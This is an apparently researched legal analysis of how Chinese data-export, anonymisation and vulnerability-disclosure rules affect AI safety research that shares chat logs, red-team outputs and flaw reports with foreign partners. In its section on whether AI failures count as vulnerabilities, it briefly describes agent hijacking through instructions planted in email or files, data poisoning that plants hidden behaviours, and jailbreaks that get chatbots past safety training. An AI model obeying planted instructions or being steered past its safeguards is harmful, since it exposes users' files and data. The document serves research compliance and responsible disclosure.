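Suppose a team has 10,000 conversations and replaces every account name with a random code. One user says they are the only anaesthetist at a named county hospital, then asks about antidepressants. That detail identifies the user even if the team destroys the key linking codes to names. Deleting the hospital's name might not be enough either, because the user may have asked the same question on a public forum or mentioned a bus route that reveals the town.

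Checking for this is slow, and official methods are of little help. The draft technical standard on anonymisation published by Beijing's municipal market regulator excludes unstructured data, and chat logs are mostly free text, which is unstructured.

Statistics are easier. Xu recommends *differential privacy* for information that will become public, a method that adds random noise to results so that one person's record makes little difference to them. Take two databases, *x* and *y*, that differ in a single record, and a randomised method *M* for producing results. *M* satisfies the standard if, for every set *S* of possible results,

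Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*y*) ∈ *S*].

The number ε measures the method's privacy loss. At zero, the results are equally likely with either database, so they reveal nothing about that record. At 1, which Xu describes as generally considered ideal, a given result can be at most about 2.7 times as likely with one database as with the other. A team could use this method to publish how often a chatbot refused questions about self-harm, but not to publish readable conversations, from which safety researchers often learn most.

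For sharing data with a particular partner, Xu proposes a sealed computing environment with no link to outside data. The logs would be personal information when they entered, but could count as anonymised during the analysis, and the team would assess the outputs separately. A trained model could leave only if nobody could use it to identify an individual. This is a scholar's proposal, though, and the CAC's definition of export includes giving a foreign researcher access to records held in China.

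#### Model outputs

If a red-team prompt makes a chatbot produce a real person's name and home address, the saved output is personal information too. Article 27 could allow some uses if the address was on a public website when the developer collected it, but the team would have to check whether it was.

It is less obvious whether false statements count as personal information. Chatbots sometimes invent a criminal record for a real person. A draft guide described by Bird & Bird defines information as "related" to someone if its content, purpose or result involves that person, and does not require the information to be true. An invented accusation against a named professor would therefore probably count, but not one against a fictional character. The simplest precaution is to replace real details with dummy ones before sending the outputs, and to tell the partner what kind of detail each one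 replaced. The partner can then see, for example, that the model leaked an address without seeing the address itself.

### Three routes out of China

If the data is still personal information, article 38 of the PIPL gives the exporter three main routes: a security assessment by the CAC, a standard contract with the recipient, or certification by a specialised body. It also allows exports under treaties or on other conditions that the CAC sets. Whichever route applies, the exporter must make sure that the recipient protects the information to the PIPL's standard.

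The routes became usable at different times. The CAC's measures on the security assessment took effect in September 2022, and its contract template followed in 2023. Detailed measures for certification came only in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity 2025 Year in Review* (2026). Certification seems best suited to organisations that send data abroad regularly, while a university with one short study would be more likely to use the contract.

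An exporter that reached certain thresholds had no choice. Article 4 of the 2022 measures, in Creemers's 2022 translation, made a security assessment compulsory for:

- any export of important data;
- any export of personal information by an operator of critical information infrastructure, or by an organisation handling the information of more than 1 million people;
- exports of personal information by an organisation that had sent abroad the information of more than 100,000 people, or the sensitive information of more than 10,000, since 1 January of the previous year;
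- other cases that the CAC specified.

The CAC relaxed these thresholds in 2024, but the original ones explain why the rules alarmed so many people. A chatbot company with 2 million users needed an assessment to send a single identifiable conversation abroad. The running totals could span almost two years and covered exports by the whole organisation, not just one project. If a university's medical school had already exported 9,800 patients' records, an AI lab at the same university could put the university over the limit by exporting 300 conversations about health.

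### A security assessment step by step

Article 5 of the 2022 measures requires the applicant to start with a self-assessment. It examines whether the transfer is lawful and necessary, how much data is involved and how sensitive it is, and what could go wrong during or after the transfer. It also checks whether the recipient can protect the data and whether people can still enforce their rights. For a study of chat logs, the hardest part is probably explaining why the foreign team needs the conversations themselves and not just the failure rate.

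The contract with the recipient has to cover the purpose of the transfer, where and how long the recipient will store the data, and what happens to it afterwards. It must restrict passing the data on and set out how the parties will handle leaks and disputes, and what the recipient will do if its owner changes or its country's laws make the data harder to protect. Some of these terms can conflict with academic practice. A journal may ask researchers to keep the data for ten years so that others can check the results, while the contract may require the recipient to delete it when the project ends.

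A professor needs documents from the university to apply for a security assessment. The CAC's first application guide, which Yang (2023) translates in *Guidelines For Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Applications (1st Edition)*, required the institution's registration certificate and a copy of the identity document of its legal representative, who at a university is normally the president. It also required the application form, the contract, the self-assessment and a power of attorney for the person handling the application, on paper and in electronic form. The application goes to the provincial office of the CAC, which checks that it is complete and passes it to the national CAC in Beijing.

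| Stage under the 2022 measures | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Provincial office checks the file | 5 working days |
| CAC decides whether to accept the application | 7 working days |
| CAC completes the assessment | 45 working days from its acceptance notice, with extensions |
| Applicant requests reconsideration | Within 15 working days of the result |
| Applicant seeks renewal | 60 working days before approval expires |

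Without extensions, the official stages take up to 57 working days, or more than 11 weeks. The CAC can extend its review if a case is complicated or the documents need correcting, and the measures don't limit how long the extension can last. They also set no deadline for reconsidering a decision, and the result of the reconsideration is final.

The CAC brings in other government departments and specialised agencies for the review. They consider much the same questions as the self-assessment, but also the data security laws and "cybersecurity environment" of the recipient's country. A well-run laboratory could therefore have difficulty because of the country it is in. Article 8 also lets the CAC assess any other matters it thinks it should, so applicants cannot know the full list in advance.

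That list does not include public benefit, and the measures do not tell reviewers to weigh benefits against risks. A team could argue that its study would find flaws affecting millions of users, but this would help only as evidence that the transfer was necessary. Officials can evidently still approve research under these criteria, since the first transfer they approved was for a medical research project.

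Approval originally lasted two years, but the CAC extended this to three in 2024. The applicant must apply again sooner if the purpose, scope or type of data changes in a way that affects security, if the recipient will keep the data longer, or if a change in the foreign country's laws affects the data's protection. Research plans change often. Adding a second language to a study might not affect security, but adding medical conversations almost certainly would. The CAC can also order an approved transfer to stop if it no longer meets the requirements.

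A company that applies for a security assessment can still be penalised. Conventus Law reports that in January 2026 Shanghai's internet regulator published the case of a hotel management company it had penalised for illegally sending users' data abroad. The company had applied for an assessment and received a result. *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (China Briefing, July 2026) covers a much larger penalty, against the travel company Ctrip. In grave cases, the PIPL allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue, and up to 1 million yuan for the individuals directly responsible. The fine on individuals is likely to worry a university administrator more than a percentage of revenue.

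### Supplying data to foreign authorities

Both laws have a separate rule for foreign courts, police and similar bodies. Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in China from giving any data stored on the mainland to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement institution without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the PIPL does the same for personal information. The Data Security Law's rule is broader because it has no minimum amount and covers data that isn't personal, important or secret, which could include a list of test scores.

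An institution that breaks article 36 faces a fine of between 100,000 and 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million if the consequences are serious. Officials can also shut down its operations or fine the staff responsible.

These articles could affect AI safety work because several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and a Chinese university that sent test results to one of them might be supplying a law-enforcement institution. A body such as Britain's AI Security Institute would not naturally count as one, because it carries out research and tests but does not prosecute or fine anyone. Being part of a government doesn't make an organisation a law-enforcement agency, and the lawmakers could have written "foreign government" if they had meant every official body.

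The Chinese term for law enforcement, *zhifa*, is, however, wider than the English one suggests and commonly includes regulators that inspect companies and impose penalties. An institute inside a ministry that also regulates AI, or one that tests models to help a regulator decide a case, would be much more likely to count as a law enforcement body. Law firms have also read article 36 broadly. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) suggested that it could cover private parties collecting evidence for a civil lawsuit, as well as foreign authorities. If that is right, the purpose of a request could matter as much as who makes it.

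No Chinese regulator or court is known to have applied either article to an AI testing institute. A cautious university might ask for approval anyway, but neither article names the office to approach or sets a deadline for a reply. Settling the point in the agreement would be more practical. The institute could state that it has no enforcement role in the project and promise not to pass the data to an enforcement agency. A court in the institute's own country might override that promise, so the Chinese team would still do well to send only the data the study needs.

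### How the Chinese rules differ from the EU's

The PIPL resembles the GDPR in many ways, and *Assessing the Chinese Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) and Beyond* (Wang, Chang and Chen, 2025) compares the two in detail. Both laws reach organisations abroad and exclude anonymous information. Their tests for anonymity are also converging. According to McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, the EU's 2026 draft guidelines consider whether a person can be isolated in the data, whether records can be linked and whether information can be inferred. This test is very close to the one in the Chinese draft guide. The EU has gone further in addressing whose ability to identify people matters. On this point its guidelines draw heavily on a ruling by the EU's top court, according to William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*. Xu discussed the same case at an earlier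 stage of the proceedings.

The EU and China differ most in their rules on transfers. The European Commission can decide that a country protects personal data adequately, and organisations in the EU can then send data there without a further transfer mechanism. Article 12 of the PIPL supports mutual recognition of data protection rules, and article 38 leaves room for treaties, but China has no list of approved countries that a university could check. The CAC reconsiders the recipient's country for each export that needs an assessment.

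China also considers national security when deciding whether to allow a transfer. EU law focuses on the privacy of the people described in the data, so a European university can usually send non-personal data such as street imagery abroad without consulting its data protection authority. The Chinese assessment covers important data as well as personal information, and a transfer can fail it even if everyone whose information is included has consented.

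Both systems leave room for retaliation and politics, but the PIPL does so explicitly. Under article 43, China may take reciprocal measures against a country that discriminates against it over personal information. Article 42 lets the CAC list foreign organisations that harm Chinese citizens' information rights, China's national security or the public interest, and restrict or ban transfers of personal information to them. A research partner banned under this article could not receive such data, however good its safeguards were.

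### The official reasons and the early objections

In the first article of the 2022 measures, the CAC said they were meant to protect people's rights in their information, safeguard national security and the public interest, and promote the secure and free flow of data across borders. The first aim had support in China. Wang and colleagues trace the PIPL to growing public controversy over data protection and a need for stronger enforcement. It also makes sense to assess a transfer before it happens, because Chinese officials have little power over a copy once it is on a server abroad.

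Many early objections were about how to comply. Mondaq's *China Officially Released Its Security Assessment Rules for Cross-Border Data Transfer* pointed out that the measures gave exporters six months from September 2022 to correct transfers already under way, but no guidance on how to do it. It was also unclear whether a foreign organisation that collected information directly from people in China needed an assessment, according to Mondaq's *CAC Formally Promulgates the Assessment Measures for Data Export*. A foreign lab surveying Chinese users online, for example, could not tell whether the procedure applied to it, and had no Chinese partner to apply on its behalf. The CAC's later filing guide counted such collection as export.

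Researchers also had trouble finding practical help. The doctoral student who wrote Loughborough University's post looked for information on how to move research data out of China and found none. The CAC may well have published a guide in Chinese by then, with an email address and telephone number for enquiries, but it would not have helped a student in England much.

The objection to the low thresholds was harder to answer with guidance. Because the thresholds were low, the same national office had to review both routine and sensitive transfers. The vague definition of important data also left exporters unsure whether they needed to apply. In September 2023, about a year after the measures took effect, the CAC proposed exempting many ordinary transfers.

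## The 2021 limits on telling foreigners about undisclosed security flaws

China's Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021, the same day as the Data Security Law. They cover only information about flaws in software and hardware, but they restrict it more tightly than the data laws restrict most data. A research team can apply for a security assessment to send chat logs abroad, but it has no way to apply for permission to tell a foreign co-author about an unpublished flaw in someone else's product.

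Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still list the Provisions among China's current rules.

### Reporting and publishing a flaw

The heaviest duties fall on *providers*, the companies that supply a product. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) summarises these duties for clients of the law firm Han Kun. A provider that learns of a flaw must check it immediately, repair it promptly and report it to the industry ministry's database within two days. If the flaw is in another supplier's component, the provider must also tell that supplier. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the report must give the product's name, model and version, the flaw's technical characteristics, and the harm it could do. The ministry can therefore have a technical description of the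 flaw before the provider has repaired it.

*Network operators* must verify and fix flaws in their own systems. The term covers most companies, as the law firm Garrigues points out, and would also cover a university with its own network.

A *finder*, such as a researcher who discovers a flaw in another company's product, has no general duty to tell the government. Duan and Xie list reporting to the provider and to four state databases among the activities that the Provisions encourage but do not require. Some foreign accounts describe a stricter rule. For example, Schneier (2021) wrote in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government. The difference may be small in practice, because a finder who tells the provider starts the provider's two-day deadline for telling the government.

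People who find a flaw may not publish it until the provider has offered a fix. If they think the public needs to know sooner, they must assess the matter with the provider and report it to the industry and police ministries, which decide whether to publish the flaw and handle any publication themselves. The Provisions require "timely" repair but set no deadline, so a slow provider can delay a paper for months.

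Finders must also publish a remedy alongside the flaw, avoid exaggerating the danger, and get the police ministry's approval to publish during major national events. They may not release tools made specifically for attacks. *Sleight of hand*, an Atlantic Council study (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), interprets the restriction on tools as a ban on proof-of-concept code, which shows that a flaw is real and often accompanies a security paper.

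The rule that matters most to joint research bars people who find flaws in a product from giving undisclosed information about them to any overseas organisation or individual except the product's provider. A Beijing team that finds an undisclosed flaw in Google's software can tell Google about it, but not a co-author at Oxford. As with data exports, "overseas" includes Hong Kong and Macao, and CSET's translators add Taiwan in their *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

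In 2021, someone who found a security flaw and broke the rules faced a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if they refused to correct the problem or the case was serious. The Cybersecurity Law set that range. Its amended version, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to 1 million yuan in serious cases and up to 10 million if the consequences are exceptionally severe, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. In those exceptionally severe cases, an individual held responsible could be fined up to 1 million yuan.

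### Whether AI failures count as vulnerabilities

The Provisions do not define "vulnerability" or mention AI models. Whether they apply to a failure found in AI safety research depends on the kind of failure, and for some kinds this is disputed.

If a coding error in a chatbot app lets strangers read other people's conversations, it is clearly a security flaw, like one in any other software. The ministry's reporting sites already accepted reports of flaws in AI products in 2021, according to the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP.

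Hijacking an agent is harder to classify. An AI agent that reads email and opens files may follow instructions that an outsider has planted in them. This can happen even when the code has no faults, because the model is processing text as it always does. But as in a conventional break-in, the outsider gains access that the owner never granted, and the developer can often reduce the risk by limiting what the agent may do. A hijack that exposes files or passwords in a named product probably counts as a security flaw under the 2021 rules.

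Chinese officials already monitor flaws in agents. Trivium China's *China’s vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026) describes an April bulletin about a surge of AI-related vulnerabilities over ten days in late March. It also describes continuing official concern about OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Some or all of the flaws in the bulletin may have been ordinary bugs in the software around the model, so the bulletin is only weak evidence about hijacking.

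Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves. A hidden behaviour planted this way in a released model looks like a vulnerability, because users have a defective product that its developer can withdraw or retrain. A general finding that a certain type of model is easy to poison concerns a training method, so it is hard to identify the "product" or the "provider" who should receive the report. An experimental model that never left the laboratory isn't obviously a network product either.

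The case for including jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training, is the weakest, because a user who persuades a chatbot to write something forbidden has not necessarily broken into anything or taken anyone's data. Still, a jailbreak defeats a safeguard that the developer built on purpose, and some people outside China record such failures as vulnerabilities, as the public AI failure database AVID does. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that hostile prompts and poisoned data do not fit the definition used by CVE, the global catalogue of software flaws. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) agrees that attacks such as poisoning fall outside the usual categories, but treats this as a reason to modernise how people share information about flaws. Both companies are discussing an international catalogue,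 which does not bind a Chinese ministry.

The publication rule gives a better reason for leaving jailbreaks out. It is written for flaws that a provider can fix, after which the finder is free to publish. Developers can block a particular jailbreak but often cannot remove the underlying weakness, so under the broad reading a researcher might never be allowed to publish. Chinese universities have published many papers on jailbreaks, and there is no publicly known penalty under the Provisions for such a paper. This suggests officials have not applied the broad reading, though they could start.

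The final ban on telling foreigners about flaws mentions only network products, whereas an earlier draft, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019), also covered flaws in services and systems. A lawyer could argue that a chatbot available only through a website is a service and therefore outside the ban. That argument would give a university little reassurance, since the chatbot is still software.

 

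The reporting duty may be wider than the ban. Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law requires providers of products *and* services to report "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks". A developer might therefore have to tell officials about a dangerous jailbreak that a researcher is still free to discuss with a foreign colleague.

On 12 December 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, launched a database to collect and verify flaws in AI products, according to the investment platform Webull. In September 2026 the security firm Venustech was among the first supporting companies named for a "national AI security vulnerability database". These official databases make it hard to argue that AI products are entirely outside the system. No known official definition settles whether a jailbreak belongs in them.

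### Log4j and the evidence since 2021

In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a vast number of programs, to the Apache Software Foundation, the American body that maintains it. The following month the industry ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also told the ministry promptly. Cary and Del Rosso take the case as a sign that researchers must also report flaws they find in other companies' code.

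The Alibaba Cloud case does not quite prove that anyone who finds a flaw must report it to the ministry. The company could lawfully tell Apache about the Log4j flaw, because Apache was the provider. Alibaba Cloud also differed from an ordinary finder because it was a partner of the ministry's platform, and it presumably used Log4j in its own products, which would have given it a provider's two-day deadline to report. The known penalty was a suspended partnership, not a fine, but it gave other companies a good reason to report to the ministry whether or not the rules require it.

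Cary and Del Rosso also found that China was publishing far fewer flaws in industrial control systems. The national emergency response team disclosed a few hundred in its database each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Waiting for repairs could explain some of the fall, but the repaired flaws should have appeared in the database later. They suspect that the ministry was not passing reports on to the manufacturers. One foreign company told them that it reported its own flaws to the ministry, received no reports in return and saw far fewer reports from China than before.

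The same study estimates that at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical, go to a separate database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. This minimum is based on the quotas that 151 partner companies had to meet, not on a count of actual reports. The partnerships also began before 2021, so the figure reflects the agency's demand for such information rather than the effect of the Provisions.

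Microsoft reported in 2022 that hacking groups based in China were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws, and called this a likely result of the Provisions. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is not enough to establish a trend.

Reports from China can fall for reasons other than the Provisions. American sanctions had already reduced reports from some Chinese companies before the Provisions existed. One researcher changing jobs can also have a large effect. According to Lawfare, Yuki Chen accounted for 62% of the flaws that the firm Cyber Kunlun submitted to Microsoft. Submissions from Chen's previous team had dropped significantly after Chen left in 2020.

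Chinese researchers still report flaws in foreign products. Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, keeps a public ledger of 2,436 flaws and has disclosed 53 of them, including some in Linux and Apple's Safari browser. Most of the recent disclosed entries have both a CVE number and a number from the state security ministry's database. Z.ai could not lawfully discuss the other 2,383 flaws with a foreign research partner. China's proposed 2026 export controls would separately limit exports of AI technology for finding such flaws.

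### Orderly repair or early access

One argument for the Provisions is that they get flaws fixed before criminals learn of them. Security researchers in many countries also wait for a fix before they publish. Schneier thought the foreign-disclosure rule blocked only the trade in cyber weapons, since researchers could still tell a foreign manufacturer about a flaw. Under Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law, officials may use information from their protective work only to safeguard cybersecurity.

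Early reporting could also help defenders. If security companies can see the reports, they can learn to detect an attack before a patch exists, but Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that companies have this access.

Critics point out that the industry ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and the emergency response team, whose partners include the Beijing office of a state security bureau. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, found that China's state security agency exploits flaws submitted to the government. An earlier analysis by the security company Recorded Future, which Cary and Del Rosso describe, found signs that the agency's database had delayed publishing serious flaws so that the agency's hackers could use them. Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* concludes that the 2021 rules give the state first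 access to unknown flaws.

The procedure itself gives the government early access to undisclosed flaws. That state hackers use reports from the industry ministry's database is an inference, but a reasonable one given the state security agency's record with its own database. The need to repair a flaw before disclosing it justifies keeping the details from the public, but it does not justify letting them reach a state security office while withholding them from a trusted researcher abroad who might help with the repair.

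### What a foreign co-author may receive before a fix

| Material | Can the Chinese team send it? |
|---|---|
| A flaw that is already public | Yes, apart from tools made for attacks |
| An undisclosed bug in another company's product | No, unless the recipient is the provider |
| A hijack that works on a named agent | Safest to assume not |
| Results from poisoning a model built only for the experiment | Probably |
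| Jailbreak examples and success rates | Probably, if they reveal no software flaw |

The exception for providers helps when the foreign partner is the company whose model the team is testing, because an employee can receive the report on the company's behalf. The team cannot send the report to a university co-author on the same project, even if the company agrees, so the company would have to pass the details on itself.

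The team may not be free to share everything as soon as the fix is released, because the ban covers "undisclosed" information and companies often release a fix without explaining the flaw. The cautious course is to publish the details with the fix and send them to the foreign co-author at the same time. The co-author might then not see a key part of their own paper until the day it comes out.

If the foreign partner discovers the flaw abroad, the Chinese team has not supplied that information. But if the team confirms that the flaw also affects a newer version, it could be supplying new undisclosed information. It is also unclear whether a foreign postdoc working in Beijing is an "overseas individual", because the term could refer to where someone is or where they come from.

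The partners can avoid much of this by deciding before testing begins who will report a flaw and to whom. The Chinese team can share its general test plan and leave the section on the flaw out of drafts until disclosure. The foreign team should also know that a provider covered by the Provisions must pass a reported flaw to the industry ministry within two days. Some foreign universities and companies may not accept that, particularly for a flaw in software they use.

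## The 2024 exemption for academic cooperation and the meaning of important data

The CAC issued the relaxed export rules on 22 March 2024, about six months after proposing them, and they took effect the same day. They override any conflicting provisions in the 2022 measures on security assessments and the 2023 measures on the standard contract. The CAC also changed the title from "Regulation and Promotion" of cross-border data flows in the draft to "Promotion and Regulation" in the final version. WilmerHale's *China Finalizes Rules to Ease Data Export Compliance Burden* (2024) describes this as a shift, at least in name, towards making transfers easier. For most researchers, the new thresholds matter more than the title or the clause that mentions academic work.

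### What the exemption adds

Article 3 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Facilitating and Regulating Cross-border Data Flow* (2024) covers data from international trade, cross-border transport, "academic cooperation", and multinational manufacturing and marketing. A university can send such data abroad without a security assessment, a standard contract or certification, "provided that such data does not include personal information or important data". The quotations are from an English text of the provisions.

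The condition means that the exemption changes little, because the three procedures have only ever applied to personal information and important data. A dataset that meets the condition did not need them in the first place. The provisions don't define academic cooperation, but this hardly matters for the same reason. The Chinese list of activities is open-ended, and Hao's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024) translates it as "such activities as". A university that tests a company's commercial chatbot, for example, would gain nothing by proving that the work was academic.

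Article 3 is still useful inside a university because a researcher can show a nervous administrator a national rule that explicitly mentions academic cooperation, which is easier than explaining why general rules do not apply. In a typical chatbot study, Article 3 covers the test questions the team wrote, the code, the failure rates and any model outputs that do not reproduce anyone's personal details. It does not affect secrecy review, technology export licences or the ban on telling foreigners about undisclosed security flaws.

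Researchers also send data abroad by publishing it. In *科学数据跨境流动治理的现状、思考与展望*, Wang Jun, Zhou Xiaolin and colleagues at the science ministry's evaluation centre distinguish "active" transfers from "passive" ones, which result from open sharing. A test set in a public repository would be a passive transfer. If it contains only invented conversations, Article 3 covers it just as it would if the set were emailed to a co-author.

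### The current thresholds

The provisions set new thresholds for personal information, based on how many people's information an institution has exported since 1 January of the current year.

| What the institution exports | Procedure |
|---|---|
| No personal information or important data | None |
| Non-sensitive information on fewer than 100,000 people | None |
| Non-sensitive information on 100,000 to just under 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
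| Sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Non-sensitive information on 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive information on 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Any important data | Security assessment |
| Any personal information or important data held by an operator of critical information infrastructure | Security assessment, unless another exemption applies |

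The original rules required a company with more than 1 million users to get an assessment before exporting any personal information. The size of the user base no longer matters by itself, so a large chatbot company can send a foreign university questions about spreadsheets from 5,000 users without applying to anyone.

Chat logs usually contain some sensitive information, which the exemption for small exports excludes. The provisions set no minimum for such information, so if one user out of 5,000 describes a diagnosis and remains identifiable, the institution needs a standard contract or certification for that user's information. The team can screen the logs and remove such conversations, but it would need them for a study of how chatbots handle mental illness.

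The thresholds still apply to the whole institution, although the count now returns to zero each January. Beijing's rules for its own zones count someone with 40 conversations as one person and exclude most transfers that are exempt on other grounds. Inside Privacy's *China Eases Restrictions on Cross-Border Data Flows* gives the example of employees, whom a company can leave out when checking whether it has reached 100,000 people.

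These other exemptions have no upper limit and can include sensitive information:

- information that an institution really needs to send abroad to make or carry out a contract with the person, such as a flight booking or visa application;
- staff information that it really needs to send for cross-border personnel management, under lawful labour rules and a collective contract;
- information needed in an emergency to protect someone's life, health or property.

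The contract exemption should cover the passport details a foreign university needs to arrange a Chinese researcher's visit. It might also cover the bank details of people in China whom a foreign lab pays to rate answers. The staff exemption is less predictable. The CAC issued more guidance on it in July 2026 in *Questions and Answers on Policies and Regulations for Administration of the Security* (listed in Mok, 2026).

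Under Article 10 of the provisions, a team that does not have to complete an export procedure must still meet the PIPL's requirements on notice, consent and impact assessments. For example, a team sending ordinary conversations from 500 people may need consent from each of them even if it has nothing to file with the CAC.

The PIPL's assessment requirement for state bodies ranks above the CAC's provisions. If a public university counts as a state body, its lawyers would have to decide whether it can safely use the exemption for small exports.

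In a set of answers in January 2026, the CAC discouraged universities, perhaps unintentionally, from applying for a security assessment as a precaution when a standard contract would do. According to Mondaq's *Data Newsletter* (2026), an exporter that volunteers for an assessment must still comply with it. A university that was refused presumably could not then use the contract instead.

For projects that do need an assessment, approval now lasts three years. In the 60 working days before it expires, an exporter can ask for another three years if the transfer has not changed in a way that would require a new application. Three years covers many research grants, but a project that adds new kinds of data halfway through may have to apply again.

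### Foreign data that passes through China

Article 4 exempts a Chinese team from all three procedures when it returns personal information that a partner collected abroad, provided that the processing in China added no personal information or important data from China. The exemption applies regardless of how many people the information covers.

Suppose a Canadian lab sends 200,000 users' conversations to Hangzhou, where a team labels each answer as safe or unsafe. The team can send the labelled file back, even though it covers twice as many people as the limit for small exports and some of the conversations concern health. But if the team adds the names of its Chinese raters, it introduces personal information from China. Returning the labels with no record of who gave them would be simpler, unless the study is about disagreement between raters.

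Mixing datasets causes the same problem. If the Hangzhou team merges the Canadian conversations with Chinese ones to compare them, the combined file no longer meets the condition. The team could instead keep the files apart and send the Chinese results only as totals.

The exemption also gives researchers a reason to design studies around foreign data. A Chinese team and a foreign partner that want to study real users' chatbot conversations could use the partner's logs instead of exporting Chinese ones. The researchers would then learn much less about how people in China use chatbots.

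### Who decides that data is important

Under Article 3, researchers still need to know whether they hold important data. The statutory definition does not help much. In *China's Free Trade Zone Negative Lists* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper calls the definition "notoriously broad" and finds most of the regulators' sector-specific standards too general as well.

Article 2 reduces the risk that the definition creates for exporters. They must identify and report important data under the relevant rules, but they don't have to submit data for assessment as important data unless a responsible department or region has notified them that the data is important or has publicly designated it as important. The State Council included the same rule in the Network Data Security Management Regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2025. These regulations rank above CAC measures, so the CAC could not withdraw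 the rule alone.

The two halves of Article 2 are not fully consistent, because exporters have to identify important data even when nobody has told them what it is. The CAC addressed this in 2025 with a safe harbour, described in Loeb & Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer* (2025). An institution faces no administrative penalty for failing to identify and report important data if there is no public standard for identifying it and no department has told the institution to do so.

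Once a regulator has published a standard for a sector, institutions working in that sector cannot wait to be notified individually. A university lab that builds driving models, for example, is expected to know the rules for car data.

Several bodies make these decisions. In Beijing, the office that coordinates the city's data security has sector regulators set criteria, sorts data into classes and sends the resulting catalogue to its national counterpart. Under Beijing's management rules for its negative list, a sector regulator's own criteria take priority, and the city's general reference rules apply where the regulator has none. Shanghai's management measures also have institutions classify the data they hold, under official direction.

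A researcher therefore has no single national list to search. The relevant text for a dataset of X-ray images might come from the national health authorities, the city or a standards body. Guangdong has its own 2024 standard on health data to help institutions and regulators there identify important data.

### The national standard

China's standards authorities published general criteria for recognising important data a week before the CAC issued its provisions. Huld explains in *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of “Important” Data* that the standard, GB/T 43697-2024, took effect on 1 October 2024 and divides data into core, important and general classes. The standard is only recommended, but the CAC directs exporters to it when they ask how to recognise important data.

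The criteria are in an annex that groups the relevant factors into 17 categories. According to Linklaters' *Guidelines on Data Classification and Important Data Identification Adopted* (2024), data that affects only one organisation or person is generally not important data. This should exclude most small collections of chat logs. A leak could badly harm the users, which makes the logs sensitive personal information, but it wouldn't threaten the economy.

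The standard treats technology more strictly. CISTEC's *中国の最近の輸出規制とその関連動向* (2024), a review by a Japanese trade-control organisation, notes that important data includes data on technologies in China's export catalogue. A technical file could therefore need both a commerce ministry licence and a security assessment. When the ministry adds an AI technology to the catalogue, data about that technology may also become important data.

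This annex was supposed to be a separate standard. According to CISTEC, officials began work on one in April 2021 and published three drafts between January and May 2022, but never approved it. For the first 18 months of compulsory security assessments, exporters therefore had to decide what counted as important data without a finished general standard, so the earlier complaints about the term's vagueness seem fair.

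### Beijing's list for AI training data

Article 6 lets free-trade zones write *negative lists* of the data that still needs an export procedure. An exporter covered by a list can send data that isn't on it abroad without such a procedure. The zones need provincial approval for their lists and must file them with the national authorities.

AI was among the first five fields on Beijing's original list of August 2024. 段 and colleagues count 23 business situations and 198 specific data fields in that version. The current list has nine sections and also applies to the national demonstration zone for opening up the city's service sector.

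Beijing's negative list includes two kinds of important data in its section on AI training data. The first is "high-value sensitive data" from research and development that relates to the industry's competitiveness, such as algorithm source code, key component data, control programs, foundation model data, results of data mining and test data. The second is any audio, image or text whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health.

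The first entry could be a serious obstacle to safety research. A broad reading makes all test data from an AI company important data, including red-teaming results. A narrower reading covers the examples only if they are also valuable, sensitive and related to competitiveness. The narrower reading fits the text better, because the broad one would make those qualifying words redundant, and companies could hardly publish code or benchmark scores without an assessment. Even under the narrower reading, a list of prompts that reliably gets past the safeguards of a leading company's unreleased model could well meet all the conditions.

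"Foundation model data" is not defined either. It might mean the data behind a model, the model's weights or both. The section on self-driving cars explicitly treats "algorithm parameters" as important data if they affect the country's technological strength, international competitiveness or industrial safety. Weights are parameters, so the weights of an advanced driving model probably need an assessment. The section for the rest of the car industry also includes undisclosed major security flaws in cars and connected-car products.

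The list is less strict than the national rules on personal information. The table shows the procedures that apply when AI companies export sensitive information for model training, algorithm development or product testing.

| People whose sensitive information is in the data | National rules | Beijing, text | Beijing, audio or images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10,000 | Contract or certification | None | None |
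| 10,000 to just under 50,000 | Security assessment | Contract or certification | Contract or certification |
| 50,000 to just under 100,000 | Security assessment | Contract or certification | Security assessment |
| 100,000 or more | Security assessment | Security assessment | Security assessment |

An AI company in Beijing could therefore send a partner the text of 8,000 users' conversations about their health without signing a standard contract, if it has met the other conditions. It would still need the users' consent. A company using the national rules would need the contract to send even one user's conversations.

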